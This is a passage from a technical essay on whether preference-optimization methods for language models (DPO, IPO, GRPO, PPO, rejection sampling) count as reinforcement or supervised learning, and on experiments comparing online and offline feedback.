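| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$, at the start | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$, margin of 20 | +0.012 | −0.012 |

The signs and relative sizes matter more than the absolute sizes, since the learning rate can make up for a constant factor. Policy gradient and GRPO, which everyone calls RL, push the correct solution up and the incorrect one down with equal force. So does DPO, which most people call supervised. Rejection sampling only pushes the correct solution up.

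DPO also differs from the RL algorithms in why its updates shrink during training. Its weight on a pair falls as the margin $m$ grows. At the start $m=0$, and the weight is $0.1\times\sigma(0) = 0.05$. A margin of 20 could mean that the correct solution's log-probability has risen by 10 relative to the reference model and the incorrect one's has fallen by 10. The weight is then $0.1\times\sigma(-2)\approx 0.012$, about a quarter of its original value. In policy gradient, the coefficient doesn't depend on how strongly the policy already favours the correct solution. The update shrinks because the policy samples fewer incorrect solutions, and because a well-chosen baseline rises with the success rate. If a team stored this pair and replayed it with fixed weights of +0.5 and −0.5, neither of these would happen, so the push against the incorrect solution would never weaken.

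Wu and colleagues go further and argue that GRPO is "secretly" DPO. With rewards of 1 and 0, a GRPO update raises the correct responses in a group and lowers the incorrect ones, so both algorithms are contrastive. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states this as a theorem. For a group of $K$ responses, $n_+$ of them correct and $n_-$ incorrect, the GRPO gradient is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n_+n_-}}{K}\,\big(\text{average gradient of the correct responses} - \text{average gradient of the incorrect ones}\big)$$

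where each gradient is that of a response's log-likelihood. DPO's gradient is the same kind of difference for a single pair, multiplied by a different positive weight. The theorem requires binary rewards and leaves out PPO's limit on large changes. It also doesn't make the total updates equal. DPO concentrates on pairs that the policy orders badly, while GRPO concentrates on prompts where about half the responses succeed, so the two sums over a batch can point in different directions.

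Wu and colleagues tested the idea by cutting GRPO's groups from 16 responses to 2. If only one response in a pair is correct, it gets a coefficient of +1 and the other gets −1, while tied responses both get zero. A baseline estimated from two responses is noisy, but the coefficients are right on average. If the policy solves a problem 20% of the time, a correct response has an incorrect partner 80% of the time, so its average coefficient is 0.8, the same as in policy gradient with a baseline of 0.2.

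Across five mathematics benchmarks, the two-response version retained 98.1% of the performance of the 16-response version with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. But one 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the MATH dataset with two responses per group solved 46.8% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 56.4% when trained with groups of 16. Because both versions are GRPO, these experiments are better evidence that large groups are unnecessary than that GRPO and DPO are interchangeable. Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining differences between GRPO and DPO mainly to the setting, which they take to be online for GRPO and offline for DPO.

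### What would make a method RL?

There are several features that people associate with RL. The table applies four of them to six training runs.

| Training run | Reward model? | Samples from the current policy? | Aims at expected reward? | Negative coefficients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GRPO with a rule as judge | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rejection sampling with a rule, fresh responses at every update | No | Yes | Yes, in effect | No |
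| Reward-weighted fine-tuning on stored responses | Optional | No | Through a lower bound | No |
| DPO on stored pairs | No | No | Through its derivation | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations | No | No | No | No |

**A reward model.** Gao and colleagues say that RL methods "often" need a reward model, and the claim would be false without "often". GRPO used a reward model in DeepSeek's main experiments, but Wu and colleagues ran it with a rule that checks answers. RAFT also uses a reward model, although its loss is supervised. A reward model is one kind of judge, so whether one is used depends more on the setting than on the algorithm.

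In their summary, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues count a method as RL only if it involves **sampling from the policy**. This test excludes all RL from stored data, which is an established field. For example, *Q-SFT* adapts Q-learning, a classic RL method that estimates the future reward of each choice, so that developers can run it as supervised fine-tuning on a static dataset.

Rejection sampling on the policy's own outputs also counts as RL under this test, but not everyone accepts this. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other physical systems, says that fitting a policy to action labels "remains supervised learning even when the policy collected them". It also describes RLDG, in which developers train specialist robot policies with RL and then fine-tune a general policy on the specialists' behaviour. The second stage is imitation learning, although its data comes from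 policies trained with RL.

At least one case provides a good argument against the survey's view. Suppose the policy generates fresh solutions at every update, and a rule keeps the correct ones for fine-tuning. The coefficient then equals the reward, 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, so this is policy gradient with a baseline of zero. Averaging over only the correct solutions makes the batch gradient larger but doesn't change its direction. Two teams could run identical code, and one could describe it as filtered imitation and the other as RL. The equivalence no longer holds if a team makes several updates on each batch, as is common in rejection sampling, because the responses are then off-policy.

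Some algorithms lower the probability of bad responses by giving them negative coefficients. This doesn't distinguish learning from reward, because DPO does it too and policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline does not. How much the sign of the coefficient matters depends on where the responses come from.

A policy might have only two possible responses, one right and one wrong, and a single adjustable weight, the log-odds of the right one. If it chooses the right response 20% of the time, the gradient of the log-likelihood is 0.8 for the right response and −0.2 for the wrong one.

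- With coefficients of 1 and 0, the average update is $0.2\times 1\times 0.8 = 0.16$.
- With coefficients of +0.5 and −0.5, it is $0.2\times 0.5\times 0.8 + 0.8\times(-0.5)\times(-0.2) = 0.16$.

The negative coefficient doesn't change the average update. But if the data is a stored mixture, half right and half wrong, and the policy has improved to 90% right, the same two sets of coefficients give average updates of 0.05 and 0.25. The baseline left the average unchanged earlier only because the policy had written the responses itself.

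Negative coefficients on off-policy data can be powerful, but *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that they can make the model fail catastrophically. Dropping the negative examples gives the objective an upper limit, but it keeps the policy closer to whatever generated the data, so developers have to collect new responses sooner. DPO keeps the negative examples and shrinks their weight as the margin grows.

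**Expected reward as the objective.** This test counts an algorithm as RL if it aims to maximize expected reward. It seems to be the best of the four tests, because it matches what RL researchers say they are trying to do and doesn't depend on the judge. It includes RL from stored data. Whether DPO passes depends on whether one looks at its derivation, which starts from the RL objective, or its code, which minimizes a classification loss.

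Curated fine-tuning raises the same question. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fine-tuning on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the RL objective when rewards are sparse. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the derivation. Let $\pi_0$ be the model that wrote the stored responses, and let the rewards be 1 or 0. The policy's expected reward is

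$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\Big[\Big(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big)\,r(x,y)\Big]$$

because $u\ge 1+\log u$ for any positive $u$. The only part of the right-hand side that training can change is the average of $r\log\pi_\theta$, which is the log-likelihood of the responses that passed the filter. Maximizing it is rejection sampling fine-tuning.

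The two sides are equal when the policy is still the model that wrote the data, and the gap between them grows as the policy changes. If the policy has made a good response twice as likely, the true ratio is 2 and the bound is 1.69. At ten times as likely, the bound is only 3.3. Fine-tuning on filtered data therefore resembles RL closely at first and less closely as training goes on. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) uses the same inequality with graded rewards, weighting each response by its reward, and acknowledges that the bound is loose in practice.

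Qin and Springenberg's remedy, iw-SFT, weights each response by roughly how much more likely it is under the current policy than under the original model. This tightens the bound on the RL objective, and they report 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. In the later paper *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), iw-SFT with Llama 3.2 3B scored 5.13 on the Math500 benchmark, below plain fine-tuning at 8.65. On filtered data from a Qwen model, it averaged 31.86 across five benchmarks, compared with 30.28 for plain fine-tuning. That paper proposes a competing method, so it isn't a neutral source, but its results suggest that a tighter bound doesn't reliably produce a better model.

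The tests disagree because "reinforcement learning" is most useful as the name of a problem and "supervised learning" as the name of a way to compute updates. The problem is to maximize the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The updates come from fitting the model to given targets or labels. A method can therefore be both. DPO tackles the RL problem with a supervised loss, and rejection sampling does the same less exactly. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations is only supervised, unless one counts the demonstrators' choices as a reward.

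### Does the formula fit too much?

A sceptic could say that PPO and DPO sharing this formula is no evidence of a deeper similarity, because the formula fits any loss that depends on the policy only through the probabilities it gives to tokens. By the chain rule, the gradient of such a loss is a weighted sum of log-likelihood gradients, where the weights are the derivatives of the loss with respect to each log-probability. The loss for ordinary pretraining also fits.

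The formula also uses one symbol, $\mathcal{D}$, for two different things. In supervised fine-tuning, $\mathcal{D}$ is a fixed dataset, but in policy gradient it includes the policy's own responses, so it changes with every update. If every response has a coefficient of 1, a model trained on a dataset of demonstrations learns to imitate them, while a model trained on its own fresh responses learns nothing, because the average update is zero. What a method does therefore depends on where the responses come from as well as on their coefficients.

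Jiang, Zhang and colleagues provide an example of how far this kind of unification can stretch. They write supervised fine-tuning as RL on the policy's own samples, with a "proxy reward" of

$$\frac{\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

The gradient for maximizing the log-likelihood of a demonstration $y^*$ equals a policy gradient with reward $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*] / \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where the numerator is 1 if the policy reproduces the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. If the policy would write the demonstration once in a million attempts, the reward for writing it is a million, so the average update is the same as if a trainer had shown it the demonstration. *GFT* (2026) makes the same argument and calls supervised fine-tuning a "degenerate" form of RL, with an extremely sparse reward and high variance.

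The algebra is correct, but the reward is a strange one. It depends on the policy's current probabilities, and its average over the policy's responses is exactly 1 for every policy, so there is nothing to maximize. The gradients agree only if one treats the denominator as a constant at each step. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that training with both objectives "ultimately collapses to the RL objective", which is too strong, because they have shown only that the updates can have the same form.

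The rewriting has still been useful for designing algorithms. Dividing by the policy's probability puts a very large weight on tokens to which the policy assigns low probability, which *On the Generalization of SFT* identifies as a flaw. Its method, DFT, multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability to cancel the division. In the shared formula, DFT replaces the coefficient of 1 with that probability, so a token at 90% gets a coefficient of 0.9 and a token at 1% gets 0.01.

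Defenders of the formula can reasonably answer the complaint about $\mathcal{D}$, because *DeepSeekMath* lists the data source as a separate ingredient and records which model writes the responses. For example, it gives ordinary and online rejection sampling the same coefficient but different data sources. The data also has to be specified when the loss is fixed. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) defines the DPO problem by the preferences, the reference model and the distribution that supplies the responses, and proves that each such problem has a unique solution. If real preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, changing the distribution can change the solution.

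The reply works, but it makes the claim more modest. The formula helps keep track of what differs between two training runs. It also shows that the form of the update doesn't distinguish RL from supervised learning, but not that the two are the same or that an algorithm will work equally well with any data source. Gao and colleagues infer from the unification that supervised methods can also run online. This is true of DPO, but it follows more directly from the DPO loss, which needs only labelled pairs.

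## The argument for separating the algorithm from the feedback setting

The inference from a shared formula to online DPO is one step in a longer argument that Gao and colleagues make against both pairs of labels:

1. RL methods and supervised methods change the policy's weights through the same formula.
2. A run is online if the judge produces the preference signal live, and offline if the signal comes from storage. Nothing else decides it.
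3. Supervised methods can therefore run online too, and Guo and colleagues have already run DPO that way.
4. So neither pair of labels should classify algorithms.

Step 2 is true by definition, so it can't rule out that some algorithms work in only one setting. Step 4 follows from step 3 only with the unstated premise that a label describes the run if it can change while the algorithm stays the same. The premise seems right, and it is enough to show that "offline" isn't part of what DPO is.

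The argument is considerably weaker against the labels "RL" and "supervised". Fresh pairs don't change DPO's classification loss, so the case against these labels depends almost entirely on step 1, and the formula in that step also fits ordinary pretraining.

### The training loop

Gao and colleagues condense their view into a generic training loop. In simplified form:

```
repeat until training ends:
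    if the setting is online:
        responses <- sample from the current policy
        feedback  <- get the judge's verdict now
    else:
        responses, feedback <- load a batch from the stored dataset
    policy <- ALGORITHM(responses, feedback, policy, reference model)
```

A developer chooses the feedback setting first and then the algorithm, and can change either one without changing the other. Switching from offline DPO to online DPO changes only the setting, while switching from online DPO to PPO changes only the algorithm.

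DPO needs only the four inputs in the last line. PPO also needs the probability of each token under the model that wrote the responses, because it limits large changes by comparing the policy with that model. In the online branch these probabilities are easy to get, since that model is the policy itself just before the update. In the offline branch a person may have written the responses, as in the SHP dataset, and then there are no such probabilities.

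### What online DPO establishes

Online DPO has worked, which is a much better reason to expect supervised methods to work online than the shared formula is. The formula is a poor reason because it also fits supervised fine-tuning, and a policy learns nothing from fine-tuning on its own unfiltered responses.

Guo and colleagues trained a small language model with online DPO, using a larger model as the judge. They did the same with two related losses, IPO and SLiC, without changing either formula. Human raters preferred the online version of all three. Even without that result, the fact that DPO can train a model online refutes the claim that it is inherently offline, though it doesn't show that DPO works equally well in both settings.

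Online DPO does raise a technical problem that offline DPO avoids. The policy's weights now affect the loss in two ways, because they determine both how the policy rates a pair and which pairs it writes. Let $\ell_\theta$ be the DPO loss for a pair, averaged over the judge's possible choices. The full gradient, which Su, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Preference Approximation*, write in an equivalent form, is

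$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell_\theta] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO gradient. The second accounts for the policy's effect on sampling, and Guo and colleagues leave it out. They treat each pair as if it came from a fixed dataset, so the coefficients are still $\pm\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$.

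Leaving out this part of the gradient is probably wise, because a policy that followed the full gradient could lower its loss by writing pairs that are easy to tell apart, such as one decent answer and one terrible one. The lowest possible average loss for a pair is 0 if the judge is certain which response is better, 0.42 if the judge would pick the better response 85% of the time, and 0.69 if the two responses are equally good.

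Su and colleagues conclude from the full gradient that online DPO no longer aims at the policy that DPO's derivation identifies as best, the reference model reweighted by exponentiated reward. They present this as a bias in online DPO and suggest that it may explain why the method does worse than PPO and GRPO. But their argument differentiates through the sampling step, and Guo and colleagues' method doesn't. With only the first term, the best policy is still a resting point. Its implicit rewards already match the judge's odds on every pair, so the average update is zero no matter who wrote the pair. (This assumes that the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.)

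DPO can therefore move from the offline branch to the online one without any change to its update.

### Can PPO run on stored data?

Online DPO shows that DPO, usually run offline, can also run online, but it doesn't show that RL methods can run offline. For that, Gao and colleagues rely on the traditional view that RL methods can run online or offline. Tang and colleagues are less sure about PPO. They write that "it is not clear how to optimize the PPO loss offline", since PPO uses on-policy samples by design. This is one reason they used IPO for their comparison.

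The difficulty lies in who wrote the stored responses, since PPO's gradient is an average over what the current policy writes.

The textbook remedy is **importance weighting**. If $\pi_0$ is the model that wrote the stored responses, the policy gradient equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

A response that the current policy is three times as likely to write as $\pi_0$ was counts three times.

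Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, give a small example of what can go wrong without the weights. There are three possible answers, with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and they make up 30%, 60% and 10% of the stored data. The average reward is 0.58. The push on each answer is its share of the data multiplied by its lead over the average:

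- The second-best answer gets $0.6\times 0.22 = 0.132$.
- The best answer gets $0.1\times 0.42 = 0.042$.

The stored data never changes, so these pushes stay the same and the policy settles on the second-best answer. Correct weights would prevent this, because as the policy moved towards the second-best answer, its own average reward would approach 0.8 and only the best answer would still be above that average.

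The weights are exact on average, but they become useless for long responses because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the policy has made every token just 1% more likely, a response of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of about 21,000 and outweighs the rest of the batch. Weighting also can't help with a good response that $\pi_0$ never generated.

PPO and GRPO therefore use a separate ratio $\rho$ for each token. This keeps the weights manageable, but it ignores how much the probability of the preceding text has changed, so the gradient is only approximate. Yao and colleagues note that the approximation is reasonable while the policy is close to the model that generated the data.

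**Clipping** is supposed to keep it close. With $A$ for the token's advantage and the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearer limit. In terms of the gradient coefficient:

| Advantage | Ratio $\rho$ | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | +1.1 |
| +1 | 1.3 | 0 |
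| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 |

Once training has raised the probability of a good token by more than 20%, or lowered that of a bad token by more than 20%, the token stops contributing to the update. Training still lowers the probability of a bad token that has become more likely.

Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further, but it can't undo a step that was too large. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* that every ratio is 1 at the first update, so nothing is clipped. If that update moves the policy a long way, the tokens that are then clipped have coefficients of zero and can't pull it back.

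Clipping discards more tokens as the data gets older. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model with data staleness set to 1,024. Under the usual clipping limits, a growing share of tokens stopped contributing. Widening the limits to 0 and 5 restored fast early learning, but training then collapsed. The paper attributes the collapse to negative updates on tokens that the policy had become unlikely to write as it drifted. *BAPO* (2025) also found that GRPO clips more tokens, becomes less stable and produces less varied output as its data ages.

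Several papers try to soften the cut-off. *GIPO* (2026) smoothly reduces the influence of tokens with extreme ratios, so that old data still contributes. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) argues that any method of shrinking large ratios also weakens the learning signal.

### How far policy-gradient methods can go

Clipping works well with moderately old data. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes tests at the 1-billion-parameter scale on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that used each batch of responses for 32 consecutive updates. Two versions with clipped ratios scored between 52.1% and 53.8%, compared with 52.6% for on-policy training. Versions that left the ratios unclipped or ignored the age of the data lost 3.5 to 6.3 points. The experiment used only two random seeds, but this gap is much larger than the difference between the seeds.

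Clipping also seems to matter more than the importance weights it acts on. When Yao and colleagues removed the weights from a simplified GRPO and kept the clipping, performance barely changed, whereas plain policy gradient, which uses neither, collapsed.

They also ran a stress test in which all the data came from the starting model, which made the training fully offline, with a loss very close to GRPO's. Training was possible, but they found a trade-off between speed and stability, and the wide clipping limits that had safely sped up their other runs were no longer safe. This partly answers Tang and colleagues' doubt, since it shows that a clipped policy-gradient loss can train on stored responses, though its settings need more care.

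Another approach is to give up the PPO loss and keep the RL problem. Ritter and colleagues start from the same kind of objective as DPO, reward minus a penalty for drift, but they measure drift from the model $\pi_0$ that wrote the current batch of data. The best policy then satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) - V(x), \qquad V(x) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

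The OAPL method estimates $V$ from a group of responses to the same prompt and minimizes the squared difference between the two sides. Suppose that 4 of 16 solutions are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, and that $\beta=1$. Then $V$ is about 0.36. The target for a correct solution is 0.64, which corresponds to making it 1.9 times as likely as under $\pi_0$. The target for an incorrect one is −0.36, which corresponds to making it 0.7 times as likely. These targets stay fixed however many times the policy is updated, so OAPL needs neither importance weights nor clipping.

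Ritter and colleagues used it to train a coding model in two rounds. The starting model wrote eight solutions per problem, and training ran on this stored set for about 400 updates. The new model then wrote solutions to 4,000 of the problems, and training continued on those. The final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained with a version of GRPO, using roughly 200,000 generated solutions to DeepCoder's 650,000. However, they could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score and compared against the lower one they measured.

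OAPL shows that a method can learn from rewards, aim at an RL objective and still use stored responses. It doesn't really show that PPO can run offline, because OAPL is least-squares regression and has more in common with DPO than with PPO.

Other recent methods fall in between. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) replaces the importance ratio with a gate based on the likelihood of the whole response. Training was stable with 16 updates per batch, but the paper predicts that the method will degrade on much older data and recommends approaches like Ritter and colleagues' for that case. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) offers one explanation of why training without importance weights can succeed. The implicit target policy of such training can be more cautious than the usual exponential formula suggests,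 especially about responses with high advantages.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from data generated by an earlier version of the same policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave expert data to future work. Running a PPO-style loss on human-written answers is harder, and OAPL's success is little evidence that it would work.

### Separable, independent or useless

Gao and colleagues' conclusion could mean three things. The online/offline and RL/supervised labels might be *logically separable*, so that one can specify the algorithm without specifying the setting. They might be *practically independent*, so that the better algorithm in one setting is also better in the other, by about the same amount. Or they might be *useless*, so that a developer learns nothing worth knowing about a method from them.

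Algorithm and feedback setting are separable if each algorithm can run in either setting, but that doesn't make them independent. Suppose switching from stored data to live feedback raised DPO's win rate from 50% to 60% and GRPO's from 45% to 70%. A developer with only stored data would do better with DPO, while one with a live judge would do better with GRPO.

The argument shows, without any performance evidence, that the algorithm can be separated from the feedback setting. The separation is complete for DPO and its relatives, because their update is identical in the online and offline settings. The case is weaker for PPO and GRPO, where it depends on clipping and on data from a model not too different from the policy.

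The argument doesn't show that the algorithm and the feedback setting are independent. Gao and colleagues don't explicitly claim that they are, although a loop with a slot for the algorithm can give that impression. The three-answer problem is a counterexample. Unweighted policy gradient finds the best answer when trained on the policy's own responses but settles on the second-best when trained on the stored ones. How often anything like this happens with real language models is an empirical question.

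The old labels still have some use. If a run is online, a judge has to be available throughout training, which affects the cost. The labels also track a real difference between the algorithms. Under the right assumptions, the policy that minimizes the DPO or OAPL loss doesn't depend on who wrote the responses, whereas PPO's gradient is correct only for responses from the current policy or one close to it. Calling DPO "offline" was a misleading way to describe this difference, because DPO can learn from offline data but doesn't have to. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes the data source a separate component of its framework, much as Gao and colleagues would want, but still sorts training methods into on-policy and off-policy ones.

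## Experiments that change the feedback and keep the algorithm

To test how much the feedback setting matters with real language models, several groups since early 2024 have trained the same starting model twice with the same loss, once on stored feedback and once on live feedback. Live feedback has usually worked better. The reason is harder to identify, because switching to live feedback normally changes the source of the responses and sometimes the source of the judgments.

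### Live judgements from a language model

Guo and colleagues call their method online AI feedback. They ran it with DPO and with two other losses, IPO (identity policy optimization) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), which also depend only on the log-ratio margin $m$ between the preferred and rejected responses.

| Loss | Formula | Coefficient of the preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, which fades but never reaches zero |
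| IPO | $\big(m - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | $\tfrac{1}{\beta} - 2m$, which turns negative once $m$ passes $\tfrac{1}{2\beta}$ |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\ 1-\beta m)$ | $\beta$ until $m$ reaches $\tfrac{1}{\beta}$, then 0 |

The rejected response gets the same coefficient with the opposite sign. IPO's loss has a fixed target for the margin. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, so the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one should become about 148 times what they are under the reference model. If the margin exceeds the target, IPO's updates reduce it, whereas DPO's updates always increase it a little further.

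The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, answering prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, and answering prompts from its harmlessness dataset. The offline runs used the human preferences already in those datasets. Human raters then compared the trained models' responses.

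| Comparison | Online version better | Tie | Offline version better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, TL;DR | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| IPO, TL;DR | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| SLiC, TL;DR | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |
| DPO, helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| DPO, harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

Guo and colleagues report an average win rate of about 66% for the online versions, which matches the mean of the three TL;DR rows. Most of the other comparisons were ties, and the offline versions won only about 4%. The online models also wrote longer responses, which raters tend to like, but online DPO still scored higher among responses of similar length.

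These differences are large, but the online runs differed from the offline runs in three ways at once: the responses came from the current policy rather than other sources, PaLM 2-L judged them rather than people, and the judging happened during training rather than before it.

Online DPO's advantage over offline DPO depends heavily on the judge that provides the feedback. Guo and colleagues repeated online DPO on TL;DR with smaller judges and had Gemini Pro compare the results with offline DPO. The online version won 82% of the time with PaLM 2-L as judge, 47% with PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS. All three runs used live feedback on the policy's own responses, so that combination was not enough to guarantee a win. Human raters saw less difference between offline DPO and the run with the smallest judge, giving them average quality scores of 3.46 and 3.41 out of 5.

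Another run replaced PaLM 2-L as the judge with the reward model from the AI-feedback RL baseline, for which PaLM 2-L had also supplied the preferences. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained on PaLM 2-L's direct judgments. The 66% figure therefore measures the advantage of the whole setup, and a strong judge probably accounts for much of it. Online DPO can still win with a weak judge, though. With the XS judge, it beat offline DPO 59% of the time when the policy was the somewhat larger PaLM 2-S and the task was helpfulness.

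### The same preferences for both runs

Tang and colleagues removed most of the difference between judges. They used IPO for every main comparison and worked with four datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. For each dataset the procedure was as follows:

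1. A model with 11 billion parameters learns the human preferences and relabels the whole dataset. From then on, this gold model stands in for people.
2. In the offline run, a policy with 770 million parameters trains directly on the relabelled pairs.
3. In the online run, a preference model of the same size learns from those pairs. The policy then writes new pairs, the preference model judges them, and the policy trains on the result.
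4. The gold model compares each policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline policy on 2,048 prompts.

Here "online" means both live feedback and on-policy responses. In step 3, the live judge has learned about the gold model's preferences only from the stored pairs. The online run therefore has no extra labels from the gold model, and its advantage was not guaranteed.

Policies can often gain reward by moving further from the starting model, so Tang and colleagues compared the performance of runs at equal KL divergence from it. They tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for the offline runs, but used only one configuration for the online runs, which earlier work had tuned on summarization.

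In both settings, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The online policies generally did better at the same KL divergence, and they reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets. The difference was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two.

### Replaying the online run from storage

Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations. One was coverage: the policy changes during an online run, so it may produce a wider range of responses than the stored dataset contains. To test this, they saved all of the about 128,000 labeled pairs from the online run and used them as an offline dataset.

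If the trainer loads these pairs in their original order, the offline run reproduces the online one. It has the same starting weights and the same batches, so it makes the same updates, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware. Tang and colleagues confirmed that the final policies performed similarly. The second run's feedback is offline, because every response and judgement existed before the run began. This control shows that storing the data does no harm in itself, since each batch still matched what the policy would have written at that moment.

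Shuffling the pairs breaks this match. The shuffled dataset contains the same responses and labels, but at each step the policy trains on a random mixture of responses from earlier and later in the online run. On most of the datasets, training on the shuffled pairs did little better than ordinary offline training, so coverage alone could not explain the online advantage. The original order mattered because it kept the data close to the current policy.

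Performance stayed about the same when Tang and colleagues shuffled the data slightly, and dropped substantially only when they shuffled it more heavily. This fits the later finding that RL runs tolerate responses generated a few updates earlier.

The exception was Chat Arena, where the shuffled run came much closer to the online one, so having the right responses in the dataset seemed to be nearly enough. But this doesn't offer a way to avoid online training, because the only way to get the dataset was to run online training first.

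### Better responses, better classifiers and bigger models

To test whether offline training did worse because the stored responses were poor, Tang and colleagues had the final online policy, which was very good by the gold model's standards, write both responses in every pair. The gold model labelled the pairs, and a new policy trained on them offline. It improved only slightly on the starting model, and its win rate stayed low. The theory behind IPO suggests a better result, because the best policy maximizes its win rate against the model that wrote the data, minus a penalty for drift, and here that model was strong. But the theory assumes that the data contains every possible response. Tang and colleagues suspect that the prediction fails because a trained policy concentrates on a small subset of them.

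Another explanation was that the offline policy classifies pairs less accurately than the preference model. A policy trained with IPO can be used as a classifier, where a positive margin between two responses means the first is preferred. The preference models were indeed more accurate, at about 70% to 90% on their training data, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%.

Offline policies classified the stored pairs with 60% to 70% accuracy, while online policies scored around 50% or slightly below. But the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy also correlated little with win rate.

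This can happen because a policy can classify a pair correctly without becoming more likely to write the good response. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 3 and that of the rejected response by 8. The margin is then 5, which is IPO's target at $\beta=0.1$, but the preferred response is about 20 times less likely than before. Tang and colleagues found that the stored winning responses became less likely in all their runs, and that their probability fell most steeply in the offline ones. There was also little reason to expect the online policies to become good at classifying a fixed dataset, because the pairs they trained on kept changing.

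The experiments also included policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Larger policies did better in both settings, and on two of three tasks the gap between the online run and its shuffled replay shrank considerably. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training shrank much more slowly. A larger model may therefore depend less on the order of the data while still benefiting from the responses that online training produces. These experiments don't show whether the gap would disappear at a much larger scale.

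### A loss without negative examples

The remaining explanation was that the problem lay in the contrastive loss. To test this, Tang and colleagues switched to a best-of-two loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Bo2}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

This is rejection sampling fine-tuning with two samples per prompt, so the winner has a coefficient of 1 and the loser has 0.

Online training still beat ordinary offline training on two of the three tasks. On the third, Chat Arena, offline training did as well as online training, or slightly better at high KL divergence. So offline training can fall behind even when the loss isn't contrastive.

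The shuffled replay complicates this result. Shuffling the online data had removed most of its benefit with IPO, but with the best-of-two loss, the shuffled run nearly matched the online run over the range of KL divergence that this loss reached. The coverage explanation, which had failed for IPO, fit these results quite well.

A plausible reason is that the best-of-two loss can fall only if the winners become more likely, so the policy learns to imitate the winners regardless of the order they arrive in. IPO can also lower its loss by making responses that the policy would rarely write even less likely, which does little to improve the responses it produces. Even if this explanation is wrong, the cause of the online advantage depends on the algorithm, which is direct evidence against treating the algorithm and the setting as independent in practice. A team using best-of-two could benefit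 from a good stored dataset that would help a team using IPO much less.

### Data close to the starting model

Tang and colleagues then looked for offline datasets that worked better by varying which models wrote the two responses in each pair. The gold model labeled all the pairs.

| Writers of the two responses | Close to the starting model? | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | Both sides, approximately | Among the best |
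| Starting model and online policy after 800 steps | One side | Among the best |
| Online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Neither side | Worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, both sides | Neither side | Worse |

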